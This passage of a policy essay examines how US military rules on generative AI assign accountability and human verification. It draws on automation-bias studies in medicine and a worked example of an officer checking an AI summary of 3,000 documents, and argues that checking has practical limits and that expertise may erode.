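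Another federal department has already run into this problem. The Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined the general chat tools that the department's clinicians were using. According to FedScoop, the review found that poor oversight had created risks to patient safety and limited the department's ability to monitor errors. Standards are easier to set for a tool with a known purpose, and a separate pilot of a tool that only drafted clinical notes seemed to have more governance in place.

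The task force was to set criteria for groups of use cases, so Lugo's approach would not have required approval for every prompt. The department could leave drafting open to everyone and require a test for anything that affects safety, pay or operations. The platform's "agents," versions of the model that users customize for a particular job, would be a practical place to start. Users built about 100,000 of them within weeks in the spring of 2026, far too many to test individually. But if hundreds of units start using the same agent for rifle-range assessments, CDAO could run it on old assessments with known hazards and count how many of those hazards it misses.

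## Who answers for the output, and whether human checking works

At CSIS in March 2024, Lugo summarized the department's interim guidance as two rules: existing policies still applied to the new tools, and "a human is always accountable." A service member could not blame Google or OpenAI for a bad report. "You are the author," he said, and commanders who base decisions on the output are accountable for those decisions too. On those terms, people were free to experiment with the tools as long as they questioned the output and kept "a human in the loop," according to the CSIS transcript.

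Lugo combined accountability, verification and human approval, but a unit can have one without the others. Suppose a model drafts an order for replacement pumps. Accountability determines who answers for it if the wrong pumps arrive. Verification means comparing the part number with the catalog before placing the order. A human in the loop must approve the order before it goes out, but may do so without opening the catalog. The unit could then receive the wrong pumps even though someone approved the order and someone is accountable for it. Accountability gives people a reason to check, but they may lack the time or knowledge to do it.

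### What the rules require

The Pentagon did not publish the 2023 interim guidance, but a CDAO spokesperson gave DefenseScoop four points from it:

- Risk: military organizations should assess and manage the risks of each use instead of banning the tools outright.
- Input: personnel may not enter classified or controlled unclassified information into public tools, and may enter only material approved for public release.
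- Accountability: all personnel are accountable for outcomes and decisions made with the help of generative AI, and should verify and cross-check all output.
- Labeling: the department encourages appropriate labels on documents created with these tools.

In the spokesperson's wording, personnel "are accountable" but are only "advised" to check. The four points don't mention a human in the loop, though the full guidance may.

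The Navy's acting chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, was more demanding in a September 2023 memo. She called for a thorough human review to counter hallucinations, according to Federal News Network, and told users to fact-check the output and consider how credible its sources were. She required AI-written code to be tested in a controlled environment before anyone used it. She also held organizational leaders "responsible and accountable" for violations and unintended consequences from using language models.

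The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) put more of the burden on the individual, giving users "sole responsibility" for what they enter and for accepting what comes out. If a leader gives a lieutenant an unfamiliar tool, no training and two hours to finish a task, the leader bears some responsibility under Rathbun's memo, but the Army's sentence, read on its own, makes the lieutenant solely responsible.

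The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, issued in January 2026, is one of the clearest current rules for ordinary users. Marines must verify any output from GenAI.mil before using it for official purposes, and the user is accountable for the resulting product. The order cites the interim guidance and Rathbun's memo, so both were still in use more than two years after they appeared. Semper Admin Portal's summary of the order, *MARADMIN 018/26*, advises commands to confirm that Marines verify output. It also lists a later order that makes a basic AI course mandatory.

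The rules for press officers are more specific. Under DOD's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an office that uses generative AI for public releases must plan who will review the output. Suggested checks include whether the output attributes statements to the right people and whether newer sources contradict it. These rules don't apply outside public affairs.

In June 2026 President Trump made commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That passage concerns lawful use, privacy and civil liberties, although its wording resembles Lugo's rule. The memorandum covers accuracy separately, by requiring agencies to test AI systems and ensure they are reliable. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Trump kept the previous administration's language on human accountability but dropped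 its requirement for several layers of review before deployment. With fewer reviews beforehand, users and commanders may have to catch more errors themselves.

The Pentagon may also be short of people to help them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that CDAO address gaps in its workforce for responsible AI. The auditors also found that military AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

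None of these rules for general users specifies how much checking is enough. The Department of Energy comes closer by requiring checks "commensurate with the risks and intended use of the output." That standard would fit Lugo's task-by-task approach better than telling a Marine to verify everything, from a thank-you letter to a hazard assessment.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf doubts that reviewers can always do what such rules ask. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, and has led safety audits of AI systems. Commenting on the Pentagon's plans to use generative AI in military decisions, she called a human in the loop "not always a meaningful mitigation." She argues that when a model draws on thousands of data points to reach a conclusion, nobody could sift through them all to find out whether the conclusion is wrong.

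Her objection is strongest for conclusions that depend on a whole collection of documents. A reader can check a summary's claim that a bridge closed on Tuesday by opening the report it came from, but no single social media post can confirm or refute a claim that local opinion has turned against a military base. People could classify a random sample of 400 posts by hand, which would give the share of hostile posts to within about five percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. But they would first have to agree on what counts as hostile, and Khlaaf calls this kind of sentiment analysis "highly subjective" even for humans.

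Speed makes checking harder still. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Automation bias

People also fail to check output they could have checked. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a rule like Lugo's might affect how carefully people check.

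*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital would probably notice a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't predict how often errors would get through in practice. They show that qualified people can give up a judgment they would have made correctly on their own.

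A newer study found a smaller effect and also tested time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with suggestions from an image-analysis AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time a wrong suggestion led an expert to overturn a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is a bad sign for staff work under a deadline.

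The evidence of automation bias is weaker for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts doing tasks that fit their work, and the three studies that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Five of the other studies that found bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to care about the answer. A staff officer has much more at stake, but may know little about the subject of the documents.

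### Whether source links, training and narrower tasks help

Strohmeyer's answer to hallucination in the GIDE IX trial was to let users check the sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested that idea with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and had the chance to change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

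The sources were useful evidence of whether the model was right. On questions that three physicians rated, it was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The danger was wrong answers that looked well supported. When the model was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. These groups are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so some who were already inclined to switch may have been quick to see support in the sources.

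Chanda and colleagues don't regard this as blanket deference, because the physicians resisted wrong advice in about 65% of the cases where they had started out right. But the researchers required the physicians to rate the sources, whereas an officer in a hurry may never open the links.

Training probably helps, though the evidence for this is thinner. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they are also trained in AI. A course could teach an officer to open the links and look for what is missing, but the officer would still need time to do this.

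Narrower tasks do more to answer Khlaaf, because they can make checking much easier than doing the work. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to answers that are harder to confirm. If an officer asks which reports mention damage to one bridge and the AI returns five, the officer can open those five and run an ordinary search for the bridge's name to look for any it missed. An officer who asks for "the main developments" in the same reports has nothing so definite to search for.

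A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, gives some grounds for optimism about human checking. Researchers could not reliably tell which physicians' notes were written with the chatbot's help, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying it. But physicians can question and examine the patient themselves, while an officer who hasn't read the documents has no independent evidence to check the output against.

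### The staff officer and the 3,000 documents

Lugo gave DefenseScoop a similar example in the spring of 2024. He said a unit could have its "youngest officer" summarize thousands of documents, or have a language model do it in very little time. "Now, the problem is the quality of the output," he added. The reporter then wrote that humans would need to verify the information, but didn't explain how.

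Suppose a lieutenant gets 3,000 documents and has to brief her commander in eight hours (the figures are invented). Reading them at five minutes each would take 250 hours. A generative AI model produces a summary in a few minutes, with 60 statements, each linked to a document.

She needs four minutes to compare a statement with its source, so checking all 60 would take four hours. Checking 20 chosen at random would save two hours and 40 minutes, but if three of the 60 statements are wrong, there is about a 29% chance that her 20 include none of them.

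Even if she checks all 60 and finds no mistakes, she still doesn't know what the summary left out. She can read 48 more documents in the remaining four hours. If ten of the unopened documents contain something important that is missing from the summary, 48 chosen at random have only about a 15% chance of including any of them. To raise that to 95%, she would have to read for more than 60 hours. She could improve her odds by searching for particular places or units, but only if she knew which ones mattered.

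Using the model may still be the right choice. Without it, she could read only 96 of the 3,000 documents before the briefing, so she would also miss a great deal. The greater danger is that the commander will mistake a partly checked summary for a full reading. She can prevent this by telling the commander that she compared every statement with its source but read only 48 other documents, which is much more informative than labeling the summary as written with AI help.

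If the lieutenant misses a report, it is fair to make her explain what she did, and to discipline her if she ignored the links or claimed to have read everything. It is hard to justify punishing her for missing something that would have taken another 60 hours of reading to find. Navy tradition can be harsher. A captain may lose command after a ship runs aground even if he was asleep. But a captain controls how the crew trains and who stands watch, while the lieutenant may have chosen neither the tool nor the deadline. She might not feel free to refuse the tool, either. When GenAI.mil opened, Hegseth told personnel that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day," according to Lawfare.

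If the commander knows what the lieutenant left unchecked and goes ahead, the commander is responsible for most of the remaining risk. Lugo's rule allows for this because he said commanders answer for their decisions, and Rathbun's memo extends that responsibility to the leaders who bring in the tool. Holding only the lieutenant responsible would let the people who set the deadline avoid asking whether anyone could have met it properly.

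### Who will check the output in a generation

Lugo also worried about where future checkers would come from. He told DefenseScoop that the military had the "luxury" of subject matter experts (SMEs) who could check AI output, and that they had learned by doing the work themselves. He asked whether it would "still have SMEs in a generation or two." His example of the youngest officer summarizing thousands of documents suggests how it might not. The officer is slow but learns which offices exaggerate and what a normal report looks like, and ten years later may notice at once that a summary is wrong. If a model does the summarizing, new officers miss that practice.

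His argument depends partly on experts being better at catching errors, and the medical studies support this. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong AI suggestions far better than the least experienced, though they still misread more than half of the mammograms where the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathology experts depended less on the AI.

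There is less evidence that AI stops people from becoming experts. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office-type work in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. This fits Lugo's fear, but a result about learning on particular tasks can't show what happens over a career. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees' reasoning may weaken if they use models simply to get answers, though much of the literature behind this warning is opinion pieces and surveys. The paper also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve trainees' immediate performance.

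The mechanism probably carries over from medicine to the military, since people in both need practice to develop judgment, but the size of the effect may differ. A radiologist makes similar judgments every day and can often learn from later tests whether they were right. A staff officer may summarize something different each week and never find out what a summary missed, so the military could lose this skill without noticing. Service members also tend to change jobs every two years, as Allen pointed out at CSIS, which leaves them little time to become experts in one subject even without AI. Because the military promotes nearly all its senior officers from within, it can't easily hire experienced colonels later to make up for lieutenants who never learned the skill.

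Losing the skill of summarizing wouldn't matter if models became so reliable at it that nobody needed to check them. Until then, the military could have junior officers summarize a small batch of documents themselves before they see the model's version. Comparing the two summaries would give the unit some idea of what the model misses, and according to *Trusting the Tool*, making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Marine Corps University has adopted a policy with a similar aim, encouraging students to use generative AI while guarding against "the circumvention of critical thinking." But reading 50 of her 3,000 documents first would take the lieutenant a little over four hours, about half the time she had before the briefing.
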